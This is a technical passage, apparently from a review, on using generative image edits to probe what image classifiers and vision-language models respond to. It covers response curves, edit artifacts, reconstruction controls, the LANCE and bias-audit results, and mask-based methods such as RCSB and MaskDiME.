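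The pictures were run through three classifiers for cats and dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. As the fur darkened, the second classifier switched from "dog" to "cat" and the third from "cat" to "dog". The first still classified the pictures as dogs, although its score for "cat" rose.

To summarise such a curve, Penzel and Denzler average its steepness:

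property gradient = (1/N) · Σ |slope of the output at strength sᵢ|

N is the number of strengths, and the slopes are calculated from differences in output between neighbouring pictures. A value of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. The absolute value prevents a rise and a later fall from cancelling out.

For the dog, the property gradient was 0.0109 and 0.0110 in the biased classifiers and 0.0099 in the unbiased one. These values are surprisingly close, given that only the biased classifiers changed their decision, so the average steepness hides a difference that is clear in the curves. The gap was wider across all the dark-furred cats in the test set, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 in the biased classifiers and 0.0015 in the unbiased one.

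Random ups and downs also produce steep slopes, so Penzel and Denzler add a significance test. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, recompute the property gradient each time, and check whether the real value stands out from the shuffled ones. A smooth curve usually stands out by being less steep than its shuffled versions, because shuffling puts very different outputs next to each other. The test therefore detects an orderly response, even if it is small. When they darkened the background instead of the fur, one classifier's property gradient was only 0.00006, but the result was still significant.

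They also report that the property gradient predicts whether an edit will change a classifier's output better than heat maps do, with 82% to 84% accuracy for the biased classifiers against at most 68%. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the property gradient comes from the same outputs in which the change would appear, while the heat maps predict it only indirectly.

### What a response curve shows

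Comparing an image with a single edited version shows how much the classifier's output differs between the two, but not how it changes in between. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier and a young person whose brown hair gradually turns grey and then white. The predicted age might rise as the hair turns grey and fall again as it turns white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the predictions for brown and white hair would suggest that hair colour doesn't matter.

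They photographed toy animals on a turntable from all sides and found a real case of this. The classifier was CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. The score for the correct name was highest when the animal stood sideways and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera. A front view and a back view alone would have given similar scores and hidden the effect of orientation. No generative model made these pictures, so editing artifacts can't explain the differences in score.

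The curve also shows whether a response is gradual or sudden. Penzel and Denzler blended coloured patches into photographs of melanomas, varying the patches from transparent to opaque. Such patches appear in many photographs of harmless moles. A classifier trained on data with this bias changed its prediction to "healthy" as the patch became more opaque. Its property gradient was 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for the same type of network trained without patches. Opacity is a better scale than guidance because a given value means the same thing in every picture.

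The same guidance scale can change different images by different amounts. In the 2025 version of the paper, ten edited dogs changed colour at different settings, and so did the classifiers' decisions about them. Averaging the outputs over the ten pictures gives a gradual slope, even though the output for each picture changes suddenly. The editor also has a second guidance scale, for similarity to the original image, and changing it mostly shifted the point at which the decision flipped. We therefore learn little about the effect of fur colour from knowing, for example, that a decision flips at a guidance scale of 6. It would be better to measure the brightness of the fur in each edited picture and plot the classifier's output against that.

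Researchers also need to inspect the edited images by eye. When Penzel and Denzler prompted the editor to darken the background and keep the fur unchanged, it sometimes changed the fur more than the background, and in one case it replaced the animal. They switched to darkening the edges of the photographs with ordinary image processing. At the strongest settings, even the unbiased classifier then classified some dogs as cats, probably because the darkening had reached the animals.

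A curve can sometimes separate the feature from the artifacts, which a single strength can't do. In the worked example the total response is R(s) = 0.10s + 0.02s². A tester who makes 32 edits at s = 2 and divides the average response by 2 gets 0.14 per unit of strength, with a random error of only 0.007. The result is precise and wrong, because the true effect of the feature is 0.10. Suppose the tester makes 16 edits at s = 2 and 16 at s = 4 instead. The artifacts' effect is four times as large at double the strength, so it cancels in

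(4 · R(2) − R(4)) / 4 = (4 · 0.28 − 0.72) / 4 = 0.10

The random error is now about 0.02, three times as large, but the estimate is centred on the right value. This works only if the artifacts' effect grows with the square of the strength, which nobody knows in advance. If it grows in proportion to the strength, as the feature's effect does, varying the strength cannot distinguish the two effects, so the tester has to measure the artifacts' effect separately.

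## How much do edit artifacts change a classifier's output?

Artifacts arise at different stages of editing, and the stage determines how a tester can measure their effect. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) found several kinds when they edited chest X-rays using written descriptions. Small lettering in the corners became illegible even when they asked for no change. Removing the signs of an enlarged heart also removed the patient's pacemaker. Doctors sometimes treat enlarged hearts with pacemakers, so the generator had probably learned to associate the two. In another X-ray, removing the medical devices made the patient look more female.

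The table sorts the artifacts of generative editors by origin. (Blanking out a region has its own artifact, the filling, which causes missingness bias.)

| Origin | What happens to the picture | Present in the reconstruction too? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Fine detail blurs or disappears | Yes |
| Drift | Colours, textures or positions shift across the whole image | In part |
| Mask borders | A seam appears where new content meets old | Usually not |
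| Correlated features | The generator changes a second feature along with the intended one | No |
| Search with the classifier's gradient | A faint adversarial pattern raises the target class's score | No |

The search selects adversarial patterns for their effect on the score, whereas the other artifacts affect it only by accident, and many may not affect it at all.

Drift can be hard to see. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, explain that encoding, denoising, decoding and blending can all leave traces outside the region the user marked. The network they trained to detect such traces distinguished real photographs from AI-made or AI-edited pictures with 93% accuracy for the generator in its training data and 69% for Flux.1, the least similar generator tested. A network can therefore use these traces, but an ordinary classifier isn't trained to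 detect them and may ignore them.

### Subtracting the reconstruction

The reconstruction allows a tester to separate some of these effects. Write x for the original, r for the reconstruction and x' for the edited image. Adding and subtracting f(r) gives

f(x') − f(x) = [f(r) − f(x)] + [f(x') − f(r)]

The first bracket is the effect of running the picture through the editor without asking for a change. The second is the effect of everything the editor changes only when it makes the edit. The equation holds for every classifier, linear or not, because the two f(r) terms cancel.

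Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives the score 0.90 for "jay" to a photograph, 0.78 to its reconstruction and 0.55 to a copy with a different head. Then

0.55 − 0.90 = (0.78 − 0.90) + (0.55 − 0.78)

−0.35 = −0.12 − 0.23

Reconstruction alone accounted for 0.12 of the 0.35 fall. Without the reconstruction control, a tester would attribute the whole fall to the new head.

The remaining 0.23 may also include the effects of artifacts. Suppose the editor smeared the feathers around the new head, and restoring the original feathers raises the score from 0.55 to 0.63. The smearing then accounts for 0.08 of the fall, and the head for at most 0.15. The reconstruction can't be used to measure the smearing's effect because its feathers are sharp. The effects of seams, correlated features and adversarial patterns also remain in the second bracket, and separating them from the effect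 of the intended change takes another comparison, such as a sham edit.

The relative size of the two brackets also depends on the scale. In probabilities, reconstruction accounts for 34% of the fall in this example. Many classifiers first compute log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert them into probabilities. The three log-odds are 2.20, 1.27 and 0.20, so on that scale reconstruction accounts for 47% of the fall. Both figures are correct, so a tester who reports a percentage should name the scale.

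The control must also use the same process as the edit. In the EDICT experiments, DDIM inversion with full text guidance had a far larger error than the autoencoder alone. If the edit uses inversion and the control uses only the autoencoder, most of the drift is counted in the second bracket. Many editors that follow instructions have no inversion step. A tester can instruct such an editor to return the picture unchanged, but it may redraw less of the picture than it would for a real edit.

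Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) were early users of this control, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*. They edited portraits with a GAN that has an encoder, and compared each edited portrait with a reconstruction of the original instead of the original itself. They did this because the encoder's code for a face is imperfect, and the reconstruction and the edited portrait share that code and its errors. Both pictures have also been through the generator once, so the general traces it leaves should largely cancel in the comparison.

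However, this comparison describes how the classifier treats reconstructions, which may differ from how it treats photographs if f(r) is far from f(x). Both bracketed terms are therefore worth reporting.

### What reconstruction does to the scores

The first bracket varies greatly in size between editors. Cohen and colleagues measured it for latent shift, which moves an autoencoder's code along the gradient of the classifier's score. They ran three chest X-ray classifiers on original images and on the autoencoder's reconstructions, with no shift applied. The table shows the scores, each averaged over 500 images.

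| Classifier | Finding | Images with the finding: original → reconstruction | Images without it: original → reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all | Collapsed lung tissue | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.33 → 0.22 |
| XRV-all | Enlarged heart | 0.53 → 0.40 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| XRV-all | Fluid around the lung | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| XRV-all | Lung opacity | 0.64 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.28 |
| XRV-all | Mass | 0.61 → 0.49 | 0.41 → 0.37 |
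| XRV-all | Air around the lung | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.28 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Collapsed lung tissue | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.37 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Enlarged heart | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.40 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Fluid around the lung | 0.60 → 0.48 | 0.33 → 0.26 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Lung opacity | 0.59 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Air around the lung | 0.54 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| JF Healthcare | Collapsed lung tissue | 0.47 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.34 |
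| JF Healthcare | Enlarged heart | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.36 |
| JF Healthcare | Fluid around the lung | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.22 |

On average, reconstruction lowered the score by 0.12 for patients with the finding and by 0.04 for those without it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder removes features that lead to high scores. Results from the JF Healthcare classifier support this. Its scores fell for patients with a finding and rose for those without, which made it worse at telling the two groups apart. For enlarged hearts, the gap between the groups shrank from 0.41 to 0.14. A tester therefore can't correct for reconstruction by adding a constant to every score, and has to compare each edited image with its own reconstruction.

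Shifts of this size can change the classifier's decisions. XRV-all counts a finding as present when its score is above 0.5, and for three of its six findings, the average score for affected patients fell below this threshold. Someone who edits an X-ray to remove an enlarged heart and compares the result only with the original may credit the edit for a drop in score that the autoencoder alone caused.

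Kumar and colleagues report the opposite for PRISM. They inverted X-rays with a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, reconstructed them and ran a classifier on both versions. The changes in its logits, the raw scores before conversion into probabilities, were "close to zero". They give no figure. For comparison, XRV-all's output for enlarged hearts fell from 0.53 to 0.40, a change of about half a logit, which would be hard to describe as close to zero.

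Both results can be right, because the editors differ. PRISM works on images of 512 × 512 pixels and uses an autoencoder that reproduces fine texture well. Latent shift's autoencoder compresses a much smaller X-ray into 4,608 numbers and was trained to match pixel values, which tends to blur detail. Some of that detail is lost because the code has to be small enough for edits to produce changes that a doctor can see.

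PRISM's result also holds only for the classifier that Kumar and colleagues tested. Reconstruction made the lettering in the corners illegible but barely changed the scores, so that classifier probably didn't depend on the lettering being legible. The same reconstruction could greatly change the scores of a classifier that had learned to recognise a hospital by its lettering.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) suggests which details are most at risk in everyday photographs. It passed ImageNet photographs through the autoencoders of three image generators, trained new classifiers on the results, and tested those classifiers on unaltered photographs.

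| Training images | Accuracy | Accuracy with fine detail only | Accuracy with coarse content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

The autoencoders changed fine detail far more than coarse content, so a classifier that relies on fur texture will probably react more to a reconstruction than one that relies on outlines. But the classifiers in the table were trained on reconstructions, so the table doesn't show how a classifier trained on real photographs would respond to them.

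*The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses a related design, training separate classifiers on original images, codes and reconstructions. This shows whether information survives the encoding, because each new classifier can learn to use it in an altered form. A fixed classifier can't adapt, so it may lose accuracy even when the information is still there.

### LANCE: accurate reconstructions, lower accuracy on edits

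Prabhu and colleagues, who put the boy with the teddy bear in a bus, ran the most complete set of controls. Their method, LANCE, made that edit and many others automatically. They chose 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers tend to rely on the surroundings, and used 50 photographs from each. A captioning model described each photograph, and a language model changed one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the type of picture, such as from a photo to a painting. A filter discarded changes that came too close to the photograph's label.

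Stable Diffusion then made the edits, using null-text inversion and prompt-to-prompt editing. LANCE tried several numbers of steps that reuse the original image's attention maps, and used CLIP to check whether the change in the picture matched the change in the caption. Choosing this number automatically for each edit matters because a new background has to depart much further from the original image than a new adjective does.

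Prabhu and colleagues added two comparisons. One was a reconstruction of every photograph. The other, LANCE-R, used the same image editor but replaced a random word of the caption with a plausible word from a language model. The table shows how often each classifier's top prediction was correct.

| Classifier | Originals | Reconstructions | LANCE-R edits | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 78.81% | 74.01% |
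| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 81.91% | 79.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 85.79% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 50.13% | 48.27% |
| FID from the originals | 0 | 13.6 | 51.6 | 55.4 |

For ResNet-50, the first bracket of the equation is zero and the second is −5.85 percentage points. For ViT-B, a vision transformer, the values are zero and −6.42 points. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that the image generation process didn't cause the drop in accuracy. The result makes encoding and inversion unlikely causes, at least on average. Some individual decisions may still have changed, since gains and losses cancel in an accuracy figure. ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five choices slightly more often on the reconstructions (96.18%, up from 95.83%), so its outputs weren't identical.

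The harmless reconstructions are little evidence about artifacts in the edited pictures, which the editor largely redrew. The edited pictures have an FID of 55.4 against the originals, compared with 13.6 for the reconstructions, so they had far more room for drift, seams and accidental changes. Part of that distance is intended, because turning a forest pink should raise the FID, and nobody knows how much of it comes from artifacts.

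LANCE-R is a better control here because its FID is nearly as high as LANCE's. ResNet-50 lost only 1.0 point on its random edits, which suggests that heavy redrawing alone has little effect on that classifier. But ViT-B lost 3.5 points on the random edits and 6.4 on LANCE's, and CLIP lost 6.1 and 8.0, so for both, the drop from random edits was more than half as large as the drop from LANCE's.

LANCE's edits also don't hurt ResNet-50 more than random edits when measured by top-5 accuracy, which fell 3.6 points on the random edits and 2.9 on LANCE's. Random words change the image's content too, so these losses aren't caused by artifacts alone. But they show that a drop after a chosen edit isn't specific to that choice, since random edits can lower accuracy as much.

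### When the edit changes the right answer

An edit can also make the original label wrong. In the caption of one photograph labeled "space bar", LANCE changed "typewriter" to "stapler", and staplers have no space bar. A classifier that gives a different label is then correct, but the accuracy figure counts it as an error.

Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people about 50 of the edited images. The original label was still plausible for 95% of them, with a reported spread of 4 points either way. That sounds reassuring until one compares the missing 5% with the drop in accuracy. Suppose that 5% of the edits made the label wrong, and that the classifier no longer gave the old label for any of them. ResNet-50 had been right about 79.86% of the time, so its accuracy would fall by

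0.05 × 79.86 ≈ 4.0 percentage points

The actual drop was 5.8 points. The same calculation gives 4.3 points for ConvNeXt, which would account for its entire drop of 4.2, and 2.8 points for CLIP, out of a drop of 8.0. These are high estimates for a 5% error rate, because a classifier may keep the old label even when it no longer fits. But 50 images are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. At 1% the effect on ResNet-50 would be 0.8 points, and at 9% it would be 7.2.

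The edits that affected the classifiers most were also among the less reliable. Changing the background had the largest effect on the classifiers' confidence, followed by changing the type of picture. These two tied for the lowest label consistency, at 93%, compared with 99% for adjective edits. Background edits also received the lowest rating for success, 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region.

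Some edits also changed features correlated with the intended change. When "woman" in the caption became "lifeguard", the editor also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles. Changing "people" to "athletes" changed their apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues checked all 781 edited images for ethically objectionable changes and removed eight more, but this check would not have removed an image just because a background object had changed.

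Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from which photographs each test set contains, since a photograph could contribute several edits to the edited set, or none if its edits failed the filters. Comparing each edit with the reconstruction of the same photograph would remove this problem.

These points make it likely that the classifiers respond to context, but that the 5.8-point drop overstates how much. Single, well-defined changes are more convincing. In one photograph, an edit changed a child's swimming cap from silver to yellow, and ResNet-50's probability for "bathing cap" fell from 95% to 36%. Anyone can check whether the edited cap still looks like a cap and repeat the test with photographs of real yellow caps.

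LANCE's edits resemble those in *ImageNet-E* (2023), a fixed set of test images in which a diffusion-based tool changed an object's background, size, position or direction. Most classifiers were vulnerable to these changes, especially adversarially trained ones. Faint noise is an unlikely explanation, since adversarially trained classifiers tolerate it, but visible artifacts could still explain the results. The diffusion model limits the quality of the tool's edits, and it had trouble producing good images of people.

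### Flips with and without a direction

A label can also flip because of a change unrelated to the feature under study. Dash and colleagues measured how often this happens for a classifier that labels celebrity portraits "attractive" or not. For 10,000 portraits, they compared the labels of the edited versions with those of the reconstructions. They also made two simple changes without a generative model, mirroring the picture and brightening it. The net shift is the share of portraits that became "attractive" minus the share that stopped being "attractive".

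| Change | Labels that flipped | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 7.3% | 44% | −0.9 points |
| Brighter | 19.2% | 50% | −0.1 points |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 53% | +0.5 points |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 59% | +1.8 points |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 94% | +15.8 points |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94% | +16.4 points |

Making a portrait brighter flipped as many labels as changing the person's hair and skin. An editor can easily brighten a picture by accident, so a flip rate of 19% would be poor evidence that a classifier cares about skin colour. The direction of the flips is better evidence, because brightening moved about as many portraits towards "attractive" as away from it, while pale skin with black or brown hair moved nearly all of them towards it.

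This check removes only artifacts that push different pictures in different directions. An artifact that pushes them in a consistent direction would pass, and the X-ray reconstructions show that such artifacts exist. For example, if the generator smoothed the skin whenever it made it paler, the classifier could be responding to the smoothness rather than the paleness. The reconstruction wouldn't reveal this, because the smoothing would occur only in the edit.

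### Changes outside the target in current editors

Editors have improved since these studies, but they still change things the user didn't mention. Lee and colleagues gave Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 two instructions and subtracted each edited picture from the original. When told to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi, the editors made changes well beyond the bus, altering the viewpoint, the size and shape of objects, textures, shadows and reflections. The other instruction, to change the scene to daytime, has no clear boundary and affected the sky, the road and the objects all at once.

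The comparison consists of example pictures without a classifier's response, so it shows that unrequested changes occur but not that they affect a classifier's output. Lee and colleagues also warn against treating such difference maps as maps of artifacts. A slight shift in camera angle can make an unchanged building show up in the map, while an artifact that barely alters the colours may not appear at all.

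*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* deals with the first problem by aligning the edited picture with the original before counting changed pixels. Alignment makes the count more meaningful but hides the shift, which is still present in the unaligned picture that a classifier receives.

In *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had three people inspect each of 783 edits from an older collection. They found significant artifacts in 38% of the edits, mild ones in 57% and none in 2%, even though 85% of the edits followed the instruction. People listed an average of six differences between the original and the edited picture. The best of the 2024 and 2025 vision-language models compared found only 12% of these differences and also described many that weren't there. Both the editors and the models are now out of date, so the rates may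 be much better today. The finding that an edit can follow the instruction and still change other things is more likely to hold.

The most detailed audit of a recent editor is in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They took 48 photographs of people at work and used Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each, varying the race and gender of the face. They told the editor to change only the face and to keep the clothes, pose, expression and background. They then asked vision-language models to estimate the person's salary or education, or to choose which of two people they would rather approach. The models answer from a fixed list of options, so they can be tested like classifiers.

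The average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the edits are mostly confined to the face, and per pixel that's true. The surroundings are usually much larger than the face, however. If the face takes up 5% of the picture, the total change outside is about three times the total change inside:

(0.95 × 0.022) / (0.05 × 0.141) ≈ 3.0

The total change inside the face equals the total change outside it when the face takes up 13.5% of the picture. Much of the change outside the face may be too faint to see, but it can still affect a classifier's score.

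The audit also found that the facial expression in 12.1% of the edited pictures differed from the usual one for that photograph. Chen and colleagues left these pictures out and repeated the test in which the models chose whom to approach. The preferences changed by an average of 6.9 percentage points, but their ranking stayed much the same (correlation 0.94). Any smaller sample would produce some of that change. The altered expressions therefore don't explain the overall pattern, but a difference of a few points between two groups could easily come from them.

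A second check covered edits that left the face and body mismatched, such as a woman's face on a man's body. The estimated salary gap between men and women was 14.8% in pictures where the editor had switched the gender and 11.2% where it hadn't. So the gap doesn't depend on mismatched bodies, although they may have widened it. This comparison is less controlled than the rest of the study because the men and women in each group come from different photographs, with different clothes and settings.

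The strongest reason for caution comes from a comparison of two editors. Chen and colleagues remade the edits for 12 of the photographs with OpenAI's GPT-5 Image and asked three models the salary and education questions again. For each model and question, they checked whether the race or gender gap had the same direction with both editors in up to six occupations. The 12 resulting agreement rates ranged from 50% to 100%, and five of them were 50%, about what would be expected by chance.

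Chen and colleagues point out that disparities appeared with both editors and that the overall distributions of answers were more stable. With two photographs per occupation, random variation could also account for much of the disagreement. Even so, a gap that changes direction when a different editor generates the faces can't support a claim about how a model treats, say, male and female nurses. Repeating an edit with a second editor is easy and can expose artifacts that a reconstruction doesn't contain.

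Measuring changes outside the target also requires deciding where the target ends. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) points out that if an editor may change only the pixels inside a mask, measuring damage outside that same mask always gives zero error, even if the mask was far too large and the editor removed a healthy rib inside it. The evaluation therefore uses protected regions that don't depend on the editor's mask. Two readers who didn't know which method had made each picture also judged 240 editing requests, recording unintended changes separately from whether the requested change had succeeded.

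## How can an edit be confined to one region?

The most direct way to prevent changes outside the target region is to use an edit mask, supplied by the user or an algorithm. Every pixel outside the mask keeps its original value.

Sobieski and colleagues argue that a counterfactual image is nearly impossible to interpret unless the edit is confined to one region. When the jay's head, feathers, branch and caption all change, viewers may attribute the classifier's new prediction to whichever change fits what they already believed. If only the head changes, that change must have caused the new prediction.

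The argument is sound but limited. A mask rules out artifacts outside the region but not inside it. It also shows which region's edit caused the flip, but not why the classifier labeled the original photograph "jay". Editing the body alone also produced "bulbul", so the edit to the head doesn't show that the original label depended only on the head.

### Inpainting under two conditions

Sobieski and colleagues describe the task as drawing a picture x' from the distribution

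p(x' | f labels x' as the target, (1 − R) ∘ x' = (1 − R) ∘ x)

R is the edit mask, with ones where the editor may paint and zeros elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. The edited image x' should look natural, match the original outside the region, and be classified as the target class. Ordinary inpainting has only the first two requirements. The paper's method, RCSB (region-constrained counterfactual Schrödinger bridge), adds the target-class requirement by steering an inpainting network with the classifier's gradient.

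An ordinary diffusion model starts from an image that is all noise, so the early steps give the classifier almost no information to use. RCSB uses a related model trained to turn pictures with a noise-filled hole directly into complete ones. The surroundings are sharp from the first step, and only the hole is unlike the classifier's usual input.

Sobieski and colleagues also deliberately used an inpainting network trained on the same data as the classifier. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 5 billion images, and an ImageNet classifier on about 1 million. The researchers worry that a general-purpose generator such as Stable Diffusion may draw features the classifier has never seen, in which case a flipped prediction would be weak evidence of what the classifier learned.

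Simply adding the classifier's gradient still worked badly. In one example, the region covered a whole zebra and the target class was "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. Adding the gradient filled the region with something unrealistic that the classifier had little influence on. Four later changes to the method each lowered the FID.

They first gave the classifier the one-step estimate of the clean image instead of the noisy image, and a shape like a horse appeared. The length of the gradient still varied a lot from step to step, so they smoothed it with the rule from Adam, a standard training algorithm. The rule replaces the gradient with m/√v, where m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. This filled in missing parts of the horse.

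After smoothing, the usual guidance strength caused extreme artifacts, and they had to reduce it about a hundredfold. Dividing every gradient by the length of the first one solved this more neatly. The first push then has length 1, and later pushes are larger or smaller in proportion. With g for the smoothed and rescaled gradient, s for the strength and x̂ for the clean estimate, each step is

x_next = μ · x̂ + (1 − μ) · (x_now + s · g)

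The weight μ rises towards 1 as the picture nears completion. The classifier therefore has the most influence early, when large structures form, and the least at the end, when an adversarial pattern could be added and remain in the finished picture.

The last change was to start the region from a partly noised original, (1 − τ) · original + τ · noise, instead of pure noise. Most of the main results use τ = 0.6. As in SDEdit, a lower τ preserves more of the original, which limits the edit to alternatives that resemble it.

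RCSB can choose the region itself. It starts from integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. Keeping the top 5% of pixels gives scattered dots that don't form anything a person could name. Sobieski and colleagues therefore divide the picture into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, add up the absolute contributions in each cell, and keep the highest cells until they cover 5% of the area. A 256 × 256 picture has 256 cells, so they keep about 13. In a photograph of a squirrel, those cells covered the head.

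### What a flip inside a region is worth

RCSB was tested on a ResNet-50 with three pairs of ImageNet classes and about 2,000 photographs per pair. For zebras and sorrels, its edits had an FID of 8.0 and flipped 94.7% of decisions. DVCE, which had the lowest FID among the earlier methods, had an FID of 33.1 and flipped 57.8%. RCSB also had a lower FID than DVCE for cheetahs and cougars (17.2 against 46.9) and for two breeds of cat (23.0 against 46.6), though both methods flipped nearly all decisions for these pairs.

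The COUT metric measures whether a few of the edited pixels account for most of the change in the classifier's decision. It copies the edited pixels into the original image in stages, largest changes first, and approaches its maximum of 1 if the decision changes early. RCSB scored 0.74 for zebras and sorrels, while every earlier method in the comparison scored below zero.

These scores come from regions that covered 10% of the picture in cells of 4 × 4 pixels, so the regions were larger in total and more scattered than the squirrel's head. When the region grew from 10% to 30%, the FID for zebras and sorrels rose from 8.0 to 13.0, even though the guidance was half as strong. The settings with the best scores didn't produce the best-looking pictures, and Sobieski and colleagues prefer cells of 8 to 16 pixels for pictures that people will look at.

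One test of RCSB imitated users who draw their own regions by pairing photographs at random with irregular masks that covered 10% to 20% of the picture. Such a mask may miss the animal's most distinctive parts, yet RCSB flipped 87.6% to 96.9% of the classifier's decisions, depending on the pair of classes. With masks covering 20% to 30%, it flipped 92.2% to 99.6%.

Sobieski and colleagues present this as a sign of versatility, which is fair for an editing tool, but it's also a reason to be cautious when reading the explanations. If a search guided by the gradient can flip the decision by changing almost any fifth of the picture, then a flip is weak evidence that the region mattered to the original decision. They also suggest that RCSB often left large parts of these random regions unchanged, so a small change may have been enough. The experiment can't rule out that some of the flips are adversarial.

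One objection to masks is that whoever draws one has already decided which region matters. Using the classifier's own attributions to choose the region only partly answers this objection. Sobieski and colleagues tried 11 attribution methods on images of zebras and sorrels, and the edits flipped the classifier's prediction 86.0% to 98.4% of the time, depending on the method. Random regions do nearly as well, so we can't tell from these rates which method found the right region.

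Attributions for the current label may also miss the place where a new feature would go. For example, if a classifier recognises bulbuls by a photographer's caption, the empty corner of an uncaptioned jay photograph contributes little to "jay", so the algorithm will probably leave that corner out of the region to be edited. A fairer procedure is to try several regions of equal size, including some that nobody expects to matter, and compare how large a change each one needs to change the label.

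Regions that follow an object are easier to interpret. Sobieski and colleagues used a segmentation model that outlines whatever the user names. In a picture of mixed fruit, they confined the edit to the lemons. Making the lemons more orange changed the label to "orange", which is reassuring about the classifier. With regions drawn by hand, they changed the label from "cat" to "tiger" by giving either the paws or the snout a tiger's colouring. In a photograph of two cucumbers, changing one of them was enough to change the label to "zucchini".

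A mask can also protect parts of an image that the generator would draw badly. Generators are known for getting hands wrong, for example, so when the target was a different species of snake, limiting the edit to the animal kept the generator from distorting the hand in the picture.

### Masks that move during the search

A fixed region may not fit the new feature if its shape differs from the old one's. A smile, for example, takes up more space than a closed mouth. *MaskDiME* therefore recomputes the region at every denoising step.

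The method takes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the current clean estimate, averages its absolute value over the three colour channels, and keeps the highest k% of pixels. This is the larger mask, M_z. The smaller mask, M_x, keeps only the strongest part of M_z, usually half. Both then grow by a few pixels, so that isolated dots join up. If z is the noisy picture and x_t is the picture that the classifier receives, the two updates are

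z_{t−1} = M_z ∘ (guided denoising step) + (1 − M_z) ∘ (original with noise added)

x_{t−1} = M_x ∘ (clean estimate) + (1 − M_x) ∘ (original)

The first line allows changes inside M_z and resets everything else to the original at the right noise level. The second line sets the classifier's input for the next step. With the same mask in both lines, the classifier's gradient shrank as the image approached the target class, and the terms that pull the image back towards the original became dominant. A smaller M_x leaves more of the original in the classifier's input, which should keep the gradient large for longer.

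The value of k was 5% for smiles and 10% for everything else. On small celebrity portraits, MaskDiME's smile edits had an FID of 0.7 and flipped every decision, while RCSB's had an FID of 3.0 and flipped 99.8%. MaskDiME ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME and used about a tenth as much graphics memory as RCSB. The next table shows what each component contributed.

| Version | FID | Flip rate | Facial attributes changed |
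|---|---|---|---|
| Weak guidance, no mask | 95.8 | 55.2% | 6.2 |
| Strong guidance, no mask | 15.9 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Fixed mask | 4.2 | 99.7% | 3.0 |
| One moving mask | 0.7 | 100% | 2.7 |
| Two moving masks | 0.7 | 100% | 2.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a mask and then from letting it move. Adding the second mask made no difference to FID or the flip rate, but it raised COUT from 0.81 to 0.87, which means that somewhat fewer pixels accounted for the change in the classifier's output.

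The approach is weaker on datasets with many classes. On ImageNet, its FID was worse than RCSB's for all three pairs. *MaskDiME* acknowledges that noisy gradients can misplace the mask on such datasets.

A moving mask also changes what the user can conclude. With a fixed region, the user can test whether changing the head, for example, is enough to change the label. MaskDiME chooses the region as part of its search, so the user has to interpret the choice of region as well as the edit. It is therefore better for finding some edit that flips the label than for testing a region the user has in mind.

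### Masks in a compressed code

When a method edits an autoencoder's code, pixels outside the target region can still change even if a mask is applied to the code, because the decoder redraws the whole image.

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) retrained the decoder for each photograph to preserve the background. Their method, ECED, finds the region to edit with a class activation map, a heat map computed from one of the classifier's late layers, and treats every pixel where the map exceeds a threshold as editable. Over 500 optimisation steps, it adjusts both the decoder and the code for the background to make the decoded background match the original as closely as possible. It then edits the foreground with Stable Diffusion and the classifier's gradient, which it sets to zero outside the editable region.

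The background still changed, with a mean squared error of 0.0050 after the tuning and 0.0081 in the finished edits. Luu and colleagues describe the background as essentially unaltered to the eye, but a classifier could still respond to the changes. Each edit took about 150 seconds. When a different threshold made the region smaller, the flip rate in a test on 100 photographs fell from 100% to 95%.

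CLEAR, by Zeng and colleagues, uses a simpler method. At every step, it computes a class activation map for the target class, selects the areas with the highest values (5% of the image for smiles, 30% for ImageNet) and keeps only the largest connected piece. This region limits where the classifier may influence the code. At the end, CLEAR restores the original pixels everywhere outside the final region.

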